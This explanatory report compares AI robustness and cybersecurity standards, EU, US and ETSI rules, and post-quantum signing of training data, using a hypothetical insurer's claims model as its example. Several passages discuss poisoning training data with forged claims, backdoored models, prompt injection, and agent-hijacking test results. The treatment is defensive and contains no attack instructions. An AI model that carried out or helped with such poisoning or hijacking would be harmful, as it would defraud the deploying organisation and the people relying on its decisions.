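| EN 18229, Part 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

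The robustness standard used to share prEN 18229-2 with accuracy, but *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, now lists that part as "Transparency". *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, still has the old title above a description of transparency. DIN now lists separate projects for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, for the period before the standards are ready, refers providers to the old Part 2.

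EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to send its draft out for comment in late October 2025. They adopted the standard the following July, and its citation took effect three months later, about a year after the comment stage began. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could have legal effect by spring 2027. The robustness standard would have to go out for comment almost immediately to be ready by December 2027, but work on it began only in August 2026. If standards are too late, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption.

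CEN and CENELEC have already shortened the process. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with approval, and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a mistake that a security specialist points out in the draft may still be published.

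### What the cybersecurity and dataset drafts contain

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely. It has a section on each of the five kinds of attack that the Act names, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. For poisoned claims, the insurer might prevent attacks by buying only from named clinics, detect them by running filters, respond by switching off the model when it finds a forgery, resolve them by retraining without the forged documents, and control them by capping automatic payments.

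The draft also covers threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude a fraudster who wears a wig as a disguise. He would still fall under its definition of model evasion, which doesn't require the change to be small.

The part on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, red-teaming and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The AI RMF leaves those assumptions to the organisation. The clause on acceptance criteria that follows is less than a page long, so it is more likely to require providers to set criteria than to give figures for every kind of system.

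CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the draft lets a provider use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because no filter reliably finds carefully poisoned data. However, the same provision could excuse a provider that finds red-teaming too expensive, unless regulators read the justifications critically.

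According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the dataset standard is meant to cover design choices, collection and preparation, and to define ways of measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. This matches Article 10 well, but these measures, like those in ISO/IEC 5259, may miss forged claims.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The cybersecurity draft leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of this for products sold in the EU. It sets security requirements for hardware and software, such as shipping products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and providing security updates. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems take effect.

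The two laws overlap when a product is also a high-risk AI system. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This spares the manufacturer a duplicate assessment, but its risk assessment must still consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, because a product with encrypted storage, prompt updates and no known software flaws could still contain a backdoored model.

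The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover the insurer's in-house model because the insurer doesn't place it on the market. The Act would apply if the insurer packaged the model as software and sold it to smaller insurers.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

An insurer outside the scope of these laws may still have to meet a standard under a contract with a customer. A company that buys health cover for 5,000 employees, for example, could make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of the contract.

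The standard's two most relevant controls cover data provenance and verification and validation. The first calls for the organisation to define and document a process for recording where its data came from, throughout the life of the data and the system. The second calls for it to define its verification and validation measures and specify the criteria for using them. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability, so a customer should ask for that document along with the certificate.

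An auditor would probably read the insurer's procedure, interview the people who follow it and check a sample, perhaps the records for 20 claim documents. If four came from the defunct broker and their records were marked "original source unknown", the insurer could still pass, as long as its procedure allowed such entries and somebody had assessed the risk. For validation, the auditor would look for the criteria, the results and evidence that somebody acted on them, but wouldn't normally try to get a forged invoice past the model.

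The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Act calls for a provider's quality management system to include a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment. According to the British Standards Institution's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, provides such a strategy.

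### What ETSI EN 304 223 requires

A customer that cares mainly about security could ask for a more specific standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, has 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption made it a national standard across much of Europe, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

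The standard assigns duties by role. The insurer would be a "Developer" because it adapts a model, and a "System Operator" because it runs one. The open-weight model's publisher is also a Developer, and under provision 5.2.4-1.2 it "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components it makes available to others. ETSI says this is so that recipients can verify the components' authenticity. But the provision doesn't require a signature, and hashes alone aren't enough, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace the hashes along with the components.

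Under provision 5.2.5-2.1, Developers and System Operators "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". The insurer must test its system before deployment, but because this provision uses "should" instead of "shall", the insurer could have the engineers who built the model test it and still conform.

The wording on provenance is uneven too. Developers must document where they got public training data, because somebody may have poisoned the data. For other training data, such as the insurer's purchased claims, recording the source is only a recommendation. The risk hardly justifies the difference, since a broker's archive can also contain forged documents. However, the insurer must assess any outside provider it works with, and can ask about sources then.

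Under some of the firmer requirements, the insurer would have to repeat evaluations on the downloaded model instead of relying on the publisher's scores. If it chose a poorly documented model, it would have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. It would also have to keep the purchased claims out of its live systems, because training data that aren't public are allowed only in training and development environments.

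### American states and insurance regulators

Some US states have given companies a legal advantage for following the AI RMF without making it compulsory. The broadest was in Colorado's AI act of 2024. A company accused of a violation would have had a defence if it had found and corrected the problem itself, for instance through adversarial testing, and otherwise followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Companies never got to use this defence because Colorado postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

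Texas has a narrower defence, in force since 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the most recent version, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in the Texas legislature.

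The Texas defence would be of little use to the insurer. The law mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A model that pays a forged invoice by mistake doesn't break the law, so the insurer wouldn't need the defence.

In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and more than 20 states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin covers claims handling and fraud detection, and insurers may base their AI programme on the AI RMF. Regulators can ask for information on data lineage, validation and testing during an examination. The bulletin creates no new offence, but an insurer that has followed the AI RMF will have documents to give them.

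### Defence contracts and audits of large developers

The US government can also impose security standards as a buyer. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, including model weights and training data. The framework has to address data poisoning, tampering and theft, and build on existing standards such as NIST's SP 800 series. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules. A company that breaks the resulting contract clause can lose the contract, but companies that don't sell to the department have no duty to comply. The insurer would be affected only if it sought a defence contract that included the clause, for example to process claims for a military health scheme.

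Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. The insurer is far too small a developer to need one, but the publisher of its open-weight model may be large enough. If so, the insurer could ask the publisher what the auditors found.

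### Who must attack the system, and what counts as passing

The documents differ most in legal force and least in pass marks, because none of them sets a figure for every system:

| Document | Who must test | Must the test include attacks? | Pass mark | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Not by name, but the system must resist them | Provider sets it beforehand | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
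| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model's provider | Yes | None | Fine of up to the same amount |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Provider | Yes | Has a clause on acceptance criteria | None yet; after citation, no presumption |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developer and System Operator | Security testing, with no attacks specified | None | Depends on the contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified organisation | Not by name | Organisation's own criteria | Loss of the certificate |
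| AI RMF, Measure 2.7 | Organisation that adopts it | Method left open | None | None |
| Texas law | Nobody | Optional | None | Loss of a possible defence |

A company that sets its own pass mark can choose one it already meets. An insurer, for example, could accept a 40% attack success rate, document the decision and deploy the model. A fixed limit would prevent this, help small companies that don't know what a good result looks like, and let buyers compare products. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, argued that the Act's standards should be prescriptive and clear, which is hard if every provider picks its own limit.

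*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, what kind of disturbance the system faces and where people use it. This is a reason not to set one figure for all systems. Suppose one insurer's model lets through 5% of attacks but can pay at most $500 per claim, while another's lets through 1% and can pay $5,000. An average attempt costs the first insurer at most $25 and the second up to $50. A standard that allowed at most 2% of attacks through would reject the first system and approve the second.

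A limit on attack success rates also means little unless the standard specifies how much effort testers must put into their attacks. In CAISI's hijacking tests, standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time and tailored ones 81%. Under a 15% limit, the same agent would have passed against the standard attacks and failed against the tailored ones, so companies would have a strong incentive to hire weaker testers.

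It would be better to use the same testing procedure for all systems, including the attack budget, and let each sector set its own pass marks. Insurers and their regulators could then agree on a maximum expected loss per attempt. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a similar arrangement, with specific standards for particular uses under more general ones. It criticises the planned European standards for staying general, although the Commission's request called for a range of technical options.

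Until such standards exist, Article 9 gives regulators some control over high-risk systems, because a provider's thresholds have to suit the system's purpose. A provider that accepted a 40% attack success rate would have to explain to the regulator why that was appropriate for a system that sets health insurance premiums.

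## Where AI standards and cryptographic standards conflict or leave gaps

Cryptographic standards leave much less to an organisation's judgment than AI standards do. An insurer can decide how many forged invoices its claims model may let through, but an encryption device has to produce the correct output every time. An organisation has to follow both kinds of standard when it signs datasets, encrypts an archive or buys chips that protect a model's weights, and the requirements sometimes conflict or leave gaps.

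### How FIPS 140-3 validates a module

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules. Federal agencies have to use validated modules when they protect sensitive unclassified information with cryptography, and many private buyers ask for them too. The standard has four security levels. A Level 1 module can be ordinary software, while Level 3 hardware must, among other things, erase its keys if someone opens the case.

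NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. It works roughly like this:

1. The vendor draws a boundary around the module and fixes its version.
2. An accredited laboratory tests each algorithm. NIST supplies the inputs, and the module's outputs must match the correct answers exactly. Only algorithms that NIST has approved count, such as AES for encryption and SHA-256 for hashing.
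3. The laboratory checks the rest of the module, including who can use which function, how the module stores and erases keys, and what it does after an error.
4. NIST and the Canadian centre review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate for that version on the platforms it lists.

The module also has to test itself. In a known-answer test, it runs an algorithm on a stored input and compares the output with a stored answer. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf. If one bit differs, the module reports an error and stops working. A few such tests are good evidence that the code is correct, because a mistake usually makes most of the outputs wrong.

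Buyers can easily mistake validation of an algorithm for validation of a whole module. wolfSSL's *wolfCOSE* advertises signing software whose post-quantum code has passed NIST's algorithm tests. Passing those tests covers step 2 but doesn't show that the product handles keys properly.

The problems between AI and cryptographic standards fall into three groups. In a conflict, an organisation that follows one document can't fully follow another. In a timing mismatch, it could meet both requirements, but not on the same schedule. In a gap, no standard covers the matter.

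| Problem | Group |
|---|---|
| Guidance recommends post-quantum signatures, but current formats and tools use older ones | Conflict |
| Guidance recommends permanent records, but people may have a right to deletion | Conflict |
| Signatures may have to outlast the algorithms behind them | Timing mismatch |
| Module validation takes longer than updates to AI software and chips | Timing mismatch |
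| Guidance recommends private computation without an approved way to validate it | Silence |
| Module validation has no method for learned components | Silence |

### Post-quantum signatures and the formats that lack them

The most common signature algorithms, RSA and ECDSA, are secure because ordinary computers can't work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. A large quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. In August 2024, NIST published two replacements. In ML-DSA (FIPS 204), the public key contains the results of a large system of equations, and a forger would have to find the small secret numbers that produced them. SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer than the equations in ML-DSA, but its signatures are much larger than ML-DSA's.

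In joint guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend quantum-resistant signatures for datasets used in training and fine-tuning, and Content Credentials for tracking where media came from. An organisation can't do both with one signature, because version 2.3 of the C2PA specification for Content Credentials, from January 2026, allows only ECDSA, RSA and Ed25519, none of which would resist a quantum computer. The same limit applies to certificates, including those of the authorities that issue timestamps. If a camera maker used the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA, a validator would report a failure because the algorithm was unsupported.

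*ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE) and CBOR Object Signing* (Prorock and Steele, 2026), published in May as internet standard RFC 9964, removes one obstacle to using ML-DSA in C2PA. C2PA writes its signatures in COSE, a compact format for signed data that had no registered identifiers for ML-DSA. The RFC supplies them for all three versions of the algorithm (ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87). It omits HashML-DSA, a variant that signs a hash of the message instead of the message itself, because that variant needs different verification code and adds complexity. The omission matters little to C2PA, because it signs a short claim that contains hashes of the larger parts.

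C2PA (2025) says it prefers existing standards to new ones, so the registration should make it easier for C2PA to adopt ML-DSA. But the registration doesn't change C2PA's own list of algorithms. Version 2.4 of the specification came out in April, a month before the registration, so it probably doesn't include ML-DSA. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), published in July for version 2.4, doesn't mention post-quantum signatures. By mid-May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. The validators among them would need an update to check ML-DSA signatures.

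OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) has a similar problem, but mostly in its software. OpenSSF (2025) designed the format to work with a company's own certificates, simple key pairs or Sigstore. But the Sigstore documentation for version 1.1.1 of the software, from October 2025, describes signing with elliptic-curve keys, the kind ECDSA uses. Keys in signing hardware must use one of three NIST curves. Even if the insurer bought a signing device that supported ML-DSA, it couldn't use ML-DSA with this version.

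Sigstore's developers deliberately restricted the choice of algorithm. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that most of Sigstore uses one fixed combination, ECDSA on the P-256 curve with SHA-256, because flexibility has caused serious flaws elsewhere. Some web login systems, for example, let each login token name the algorithm that protected it. Attackers wrote "none" in that field, and the software accepted their forged tokens. Trail of Bits has therefore added a list of approved combinations to Sigstore, and each service's operator decides in advance which ones to accept. The company has also written ML-DSA code as groundwork, but the public Sigstore service will not use ML-DSA until there is a well-tested version in the standard library of Go, the language Sigstore is written in.

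For its own archive, the insurer can work around the conflict by signing the same manifest twice, once with OMS and once separately with ML-DSA. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, supports all three versions of ML-DSA. The workaround doesn't help with claimants' photographs, because the insurer doesn't control how cameras sign them.

### The migration dates

Sigstore (2025) lists the official US dates, and transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs, gives Google's:

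| Date | What changes | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New products and services must use the NSA's chosen algorithms, including ML-DSA | Suppliers to US national security systems |
| 2029 | Google's target for moving to post-quantum cryptography; Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt have made similar commitments | Their users |
| 2030 | NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms, according to a 2024 draft | Mainly US federal agencies |
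| 31 December 2031 | The NSA's algorithms become mandatory for all protocol use | US national security systems |
| 2035 | NIST would disallow the old algorithms, according to the same draft | Mainly US federal agencies |

These dates don't bind private insurers. A company that sells AI to the US military has less than a month before the first date, and it couldn't meet the requirement with the algorithms in C2PA 2.3.

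The authorities also disagree about which replacement to use. NIST approves SLH-DSA, but the NSA's list for national security systems omits it, as Campbell notes in *AI Supply Chain Security*. According to an IETF draft on combined signatures, some jurisdictions recommend or require that algorithms like ML-DSA be used only together with an older one. A supplier in several markets may therefore need a hybrid signature, which contains one signature of each kind.

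Campbell says hybrid signatures stay secure if one algorithm fails and still work with older software, but no single user gets both benefits. Older software checks only the old signature, so it would accept a forgery once someone broke that algorithm. An attacker might also remove the post-quantum signature and hope that newer software accepts the file with only the old one. The insurer would have to configure its software to reject any file that doesn't have both signatures.

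Shakya, Costello and Arachchilage (2026), in *SoK*, found little evidence that organisations know how to make the change. They found 25 relevant studies in the research literature. Among those on implementation, only one used the final versions of NIST's algorithms, most tested their methods only in controlled experiments, and none covered deployment or maintenance. The review leaves out products that companies released without a peer-reviewed paper, so practice may be further ahead than the review found.

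### What larger signatures cost

An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. If the insurer's broker signed each of the 40,000 documents separately, the signatures would take up:

| Algorithm | One signature | 40,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256, or Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 2.6 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 97 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 132 MB |
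| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 185 MB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 314 MB |
| SLH-DSA, largest version | 49,856 bytes | 2.0 GB |

Signing one manifest avoids nearly all of this. The broker lists a 32-byte hash for each document, which takes 1.3 MB plus the file names, and adds one 3,309-byte signature. Proving later that a document was in the archive takes another 512 bytes, for 16 hashes from a Merkle tree.

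Even separate signatures would add little to the size of an archive of scanned documents. If each scan takes up 500 kilobytes, the archive is 20 gigabytes, and the ML-DSA-65 signatures add 0.7%. The signatures would be a bigger burden for a sensor that signs a 100-byte reading every second. Prorock and Steele warn that the algorithm may not suit systems with little bandwidth or memory.

Each photograph has to carry its own manifest, so it can't share a signature with others. C2PA also requires the file to include the signer's certificate and any intermediate ones, each with its own public key and signature. With ML-DSA-65 and two certificates, the keys and signatures come to about 14 kilobytes, compared with about 0.3 kilobytes for elliptic curves. That is less than 0.5% of a three-megabyte photograph, so size isn't a good reason for C2PA to delay adopting ML-DSA.

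### Whether someone could forge old signatures later

Campbell uses "harvest-now, forge-later" to describe a threat to signed models and datasets. An attacker collects signed files today, waits for a quantum computer, and then forges signatures or substitutes false files. Campbell modelled the term on "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a spy records encrypted messages and reads them once quantum computers can break the encryption.

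The comparison is misleading because a forger needs only the signer's public key, which signers publish, so there is nothing to collect in advance. A forgery also does no harm until somebody accepts it, so the insurer can still protect its signatures at any time before quantum computers arrive, but it can't protect an encrypted message that a spy has already recorded. The same objection applies to the warning from wolfSSL, which sells post-quantum software, that attackers will be able to forge today's signatures retroactively.

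Records that have to last are still at risk. Suppose a claimant sues in 2036 over a decision the model made in 2027. By then, someone has worked out the broker's old private key and used it to sign a second version of the archive with different claims. Both versions have valid signatures, so nobody can tell from the signatures which one the insurer used.

Nobody knows whether quantum computers will be powerful enough by then. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of experts that put the chance at 34% by 2034, twice the estimate from two years earlier. Researchers have also cut the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a common form of RSA from about 20 million to under a million. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, had 105 qubits.

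A trusted timestamp on the broker's signature can settle the dispute if the timestamp is secure, because a forger in 2036 can't get an honest timestamp authority to issue one dated 2026. But if the authority signed with RSA or ECDSA, the forger can work out the authority's key too and create a false timestamp. C2PA 2.3 timestamps have this weakness because the standard requires timestamp certificates to use the old algorithms.

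The insurer can fix this by renewing its timestamps before anyone can break the old ones:

1. In 2026, the broker signs the archive's manifest with ECDSA and gets an ordinary timestamp.
2. In 2029, the insurer gets a second timestamp, signed with ML-DSA, that covers the manifest, the old signature and the first timestamp.
3. In 2036, it rejects any ECDSA signature that has no post-quantum timestamp from before 2030.

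The forged archive fails at step 3. A transparency log can also expose the forgery if the insurer securely keeps a copy of the log's 2026 root. A proof that an entry is under that root depends only on hashes, which quantum computers weaken much less than RSA or ECDSA. Without such a copy, Sigstore's short-lived keys give no protection, because a quantum computer could recover a discarded private key from the public key in the certificate.

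Campbell wants signing systems to be quantum-safe by the end of the working life of the models and datasets they sign, which could be too late. If a company uses a model until 2040 and quantum computers can break its signature from 2034, the signature is unreliable for six years. Trail of Bits is also too optimistic in writing that today's software signatures will remain verifiable as Sigstore adapts. Support for new algorithms protects only new signatures, so someone has to renew the protection on existing ones.

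### Permanent records and the duty to delete

The append-only database in the joint guidance can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for instance when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, such as when the company needs the data to defend a legal claim.

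Keeping only the documents' hashes in the database solves this for a 40-page scan, because nobody could guess every pixel, but it works badly for short records. If the insurer hashes a line with a claimant's name, a date, a diagnosis code and an amount, someone who knows the name and the year has to try only 365 dates, perhaps 1,000 diagnoses and 10,000 amounts. A modern graphics card can hash all 3.65 billion combinations in seconds. A match reveals the person's diagnosis, even though the insurer deleted the record.

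The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. It stores the number with the record, outside the permanent database, and deletes both together. After that, the hash can't be used to confirm a guess, because the guesser would also need the random number. There is then a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data, though a regulator might want evidence that no copy of the number or record survived, including in backups.

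If the insurer deleted one document, the archive would also no longer match its signed manifest and would fail the OMS check. The insurer would have to sign a new manifest for the remaining 39,999 documents and keep the old one as evidence of what the model was trained on. An auditor could then confirm that the deleted document had existed, but not what it contained.

The record identifies employees as well as claimants, because signed revisions show who made them. The insurer could give each employee a numbered signing key and keep the list of names elsewhere. Public Sigstore signatures are harder to handle because they put the signer's identity, which may be an email address, in a public log that nobody can edit. For personal data, a private Sigstore service or an ordinary company key is safer.

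None of this removes the claim from the model. The weights may still contain traces of it after the record is deleted, and membership inference might reveal that it was in the training set. The insurer could retrain the model without the claim, but a signed provenance record can't prove that a model no longer contains traces of deleted data.

### Validated modules, frequent updates and AI chips

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a particular version of a cryptographic module, and vendors have commonly waited more than a year for one. If somebody finds a flaw in a certified version, the user may have to choose between keeping that version and installing a repaired one that isn't yet certified. The certification programme has a shorter route for security fixes, but the vendor still has to submit the new version.

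References to cryptographic standards can go out of date quickly. In joint guidance from May 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended storing AI data on devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, but referred readers to the older FIPS 140-2 for the meaning of Level 3. NIST had scheduled the last FIPS 140-2 certificates to leave its active list in September 2026. If an insurer had bought a drive with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, NIST would no longer recommend that drive for new systems.

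Frequent model updates cause fewer problems if the module is small. The insurer can put only the hashing, signing and encryption code inside the module's boundary and treat the model as data. It can then retrain every week without affecting the certificate, because the module signs the new weights the same way it signed the old ones.

This doesn't work for chips that have to protect a model while running it. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to store keys, decrypt the weights internally and encrypt the traffic between chips. The cryptography is then part of a product that manufacturers replace about once a year. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to state their requirements while a chip is being designed. Suppose a chip takes three years to develop and its cryptographic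 module another year to validate. A company that wants certified chips by 2029, the later of the task force's two target years, would have had to ask for them in 2025, before the task force published its draft.

Thiergart and colleagues require validation at Level 3 or higher for the encryption devices between buildings. This requirement is more realistic because such devices already exist as separate products and don't change with each new generation of AI chips.

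### Private computation without validation

The NSA and its partners recommend secure multi-party computation for training and running models across several organisations, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three insurers want to know their total losses from fraud. The first splits its $120,000 loss into three numbers that add up to it, such as 700,000, −950,000 and 370,000. It keeps one and gives one to each of the others, who do the same with their own figures. Each insurer adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total loss, but no insurer has seen another's figure. Real systems choose the numbers so that a single one reveals nothing. Training a model this way takes many more steps, and the agencies note that it may need too much computing power.

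They also describe differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and M the program that produces a result. The program is differentially private with budget ε if, for every set of possible results S,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

Under differential privacy, one claim can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, but almost 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8, which guarantees very little. Adding more noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less accurate. Two insurers could therefore both advertise differential privacy but offer very different protection.

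Some of these techniques have standards or guidelines, but there seems to be no FIPS 140-3 validation for any of them:

| Technique | Published standard or guidance | What a validated module can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | NIST SP 800-226, guidelines for judging privacy claims | The random number generator |
| Secure multi-party computation | ISO/IEC 4922, including a part on methods that split data into shares, as above | Encryption of the messages between the parties |
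| Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data | ISO/IEC 18033-6, with two schemes too limited to train a neural network by themselves | Ordinary encryption of stored data |

A supplier could truthfully advertise "FIPS-validated encryption" even if the certificate covers only the connection between two insurers and the protocol meant to keep their claims secret has had no comparable test. NIST has invited researchers to submit schemes for multi-party computation and related techniques, but this is an early step and may not lead to standards.

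Exact tests wouldn't be enough for differential privacy. A laboratory could give the program a fixed random seed and check that it adds the expected noise. But suppose an insurer's program protects each claim with ε = 1, and one claimant has made five claims. For that person, ε is 5, and the limit on how much their data can change the probability of any result rises from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148. The program's arithmetic would still be correct in every test, even though the insurer meant to protect people rather than individual claims. An evaluator would have to examine what counts as one person's data, which is closer to validating a model than to testing an encryption device.

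### Learned components inside a module

A vendor might want to put a small neural network inside a cryptographic module. The network could monitor the device's power supply and erase the keys if it detects signs of tampering, or it could recognise an authorised user's face.

The laboratory could run a known-answer test on the network by giving it a stored input and checking for the stored output. This would show that nobody had changed the weights, provided that the device always does the arithmetic in the same order. It wouldn't show whether the network recognises kinds of tampering that weren't in its training data. A programmer can check AES code against a short specification, but no specification lists every pattern that indicates tampering.

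Cryptographic module validation accepts some statistical evidence. To validate a source of randomness, a laboratory analyses at least a million samples and estimates how unpredictable they are. The vendor also has to explain why the source behaves as it does, usually from the physics of a simple circuit, and nobody can give a comparable explanation for a neural network with a million weights.

FIPS 140-2 also required that a random login attempt have less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. To show this for a face recognition network with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need about three million independent attempts without a false match. This test would cover only random faces, but an attacker might wear a mask designed to fool the network.

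There seems to be no validation scheme for learned components of this kind. Until one exists, a vendor can keep the network outside the module's boundary and allow it only to add restrictions. For example, a tampering detector could lock the device but never unlock it. If it missed an attack, the module's ordinary protections would still apply. However, a false alarm could stop the insurer from signing or decrypting anything.

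### Attacks on cryptography by AI

AI already helps attackers extract keys from physical devices. A chip's power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and neural networks are good at finding such patterns. Mothukuri and Parizi describe an attack that recovered an AES key from a single power measurement of a protected device, compared with the millions an older method needs. Researchers have also published a single-measurement attack on a version of Kyber, the encryption algorithm that NIST standardised as ML-KEM. ML-DSA also needs careful engineering to resist such attacks. Known-answer tests can't detect this weakness, because a device that leaks its key still gives the right answers. FIPS 140-3 has a section on such attacks, but NIST at first approved no tests for it.

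An attack on the cryptographic algorithms themselves would be more serious because it would affect every device that uses them. Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that language models can't carry out such an attack. In the benchmark they cite, 18 models attempted 2,358 decryption problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 45%, and no model broke a modern algorithm. But these models are far weaker than current ones, and the benchmark tested whether they could decrypt messages, not whether they could find a mathematical flaw with the help of programs and proof checkers. The result therefore doesn't support the view that language models are fundamentally unable to break modern algorithms.

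Nothing in the standards suggests that AI has broken any algorithm named here. In May 2026, RFC 9964 listed all three versions of ML-DSA as recommended, and in November Shakya and colleagues still used FIPS 204 and 205 as their baseline. This is only indirect evidence, since standards bodies react slowly and someone who found an attack might keep it secret.

The insurer can protect its archive against an unexpected break in either signature scheme by signing the manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and requiring both signatures, which together take up only about 11 kilobytes. A flaw in the mathematics behind ML-DSA wouldn't help anyone forge an SLH-DSA signature. Both signatures would still depend on the hashes in the manifest, so the insurer could also list a second hash of each document from SHA-3, which has a different design from SHA-256. This would add 1.3 MB for 40,000 documents.
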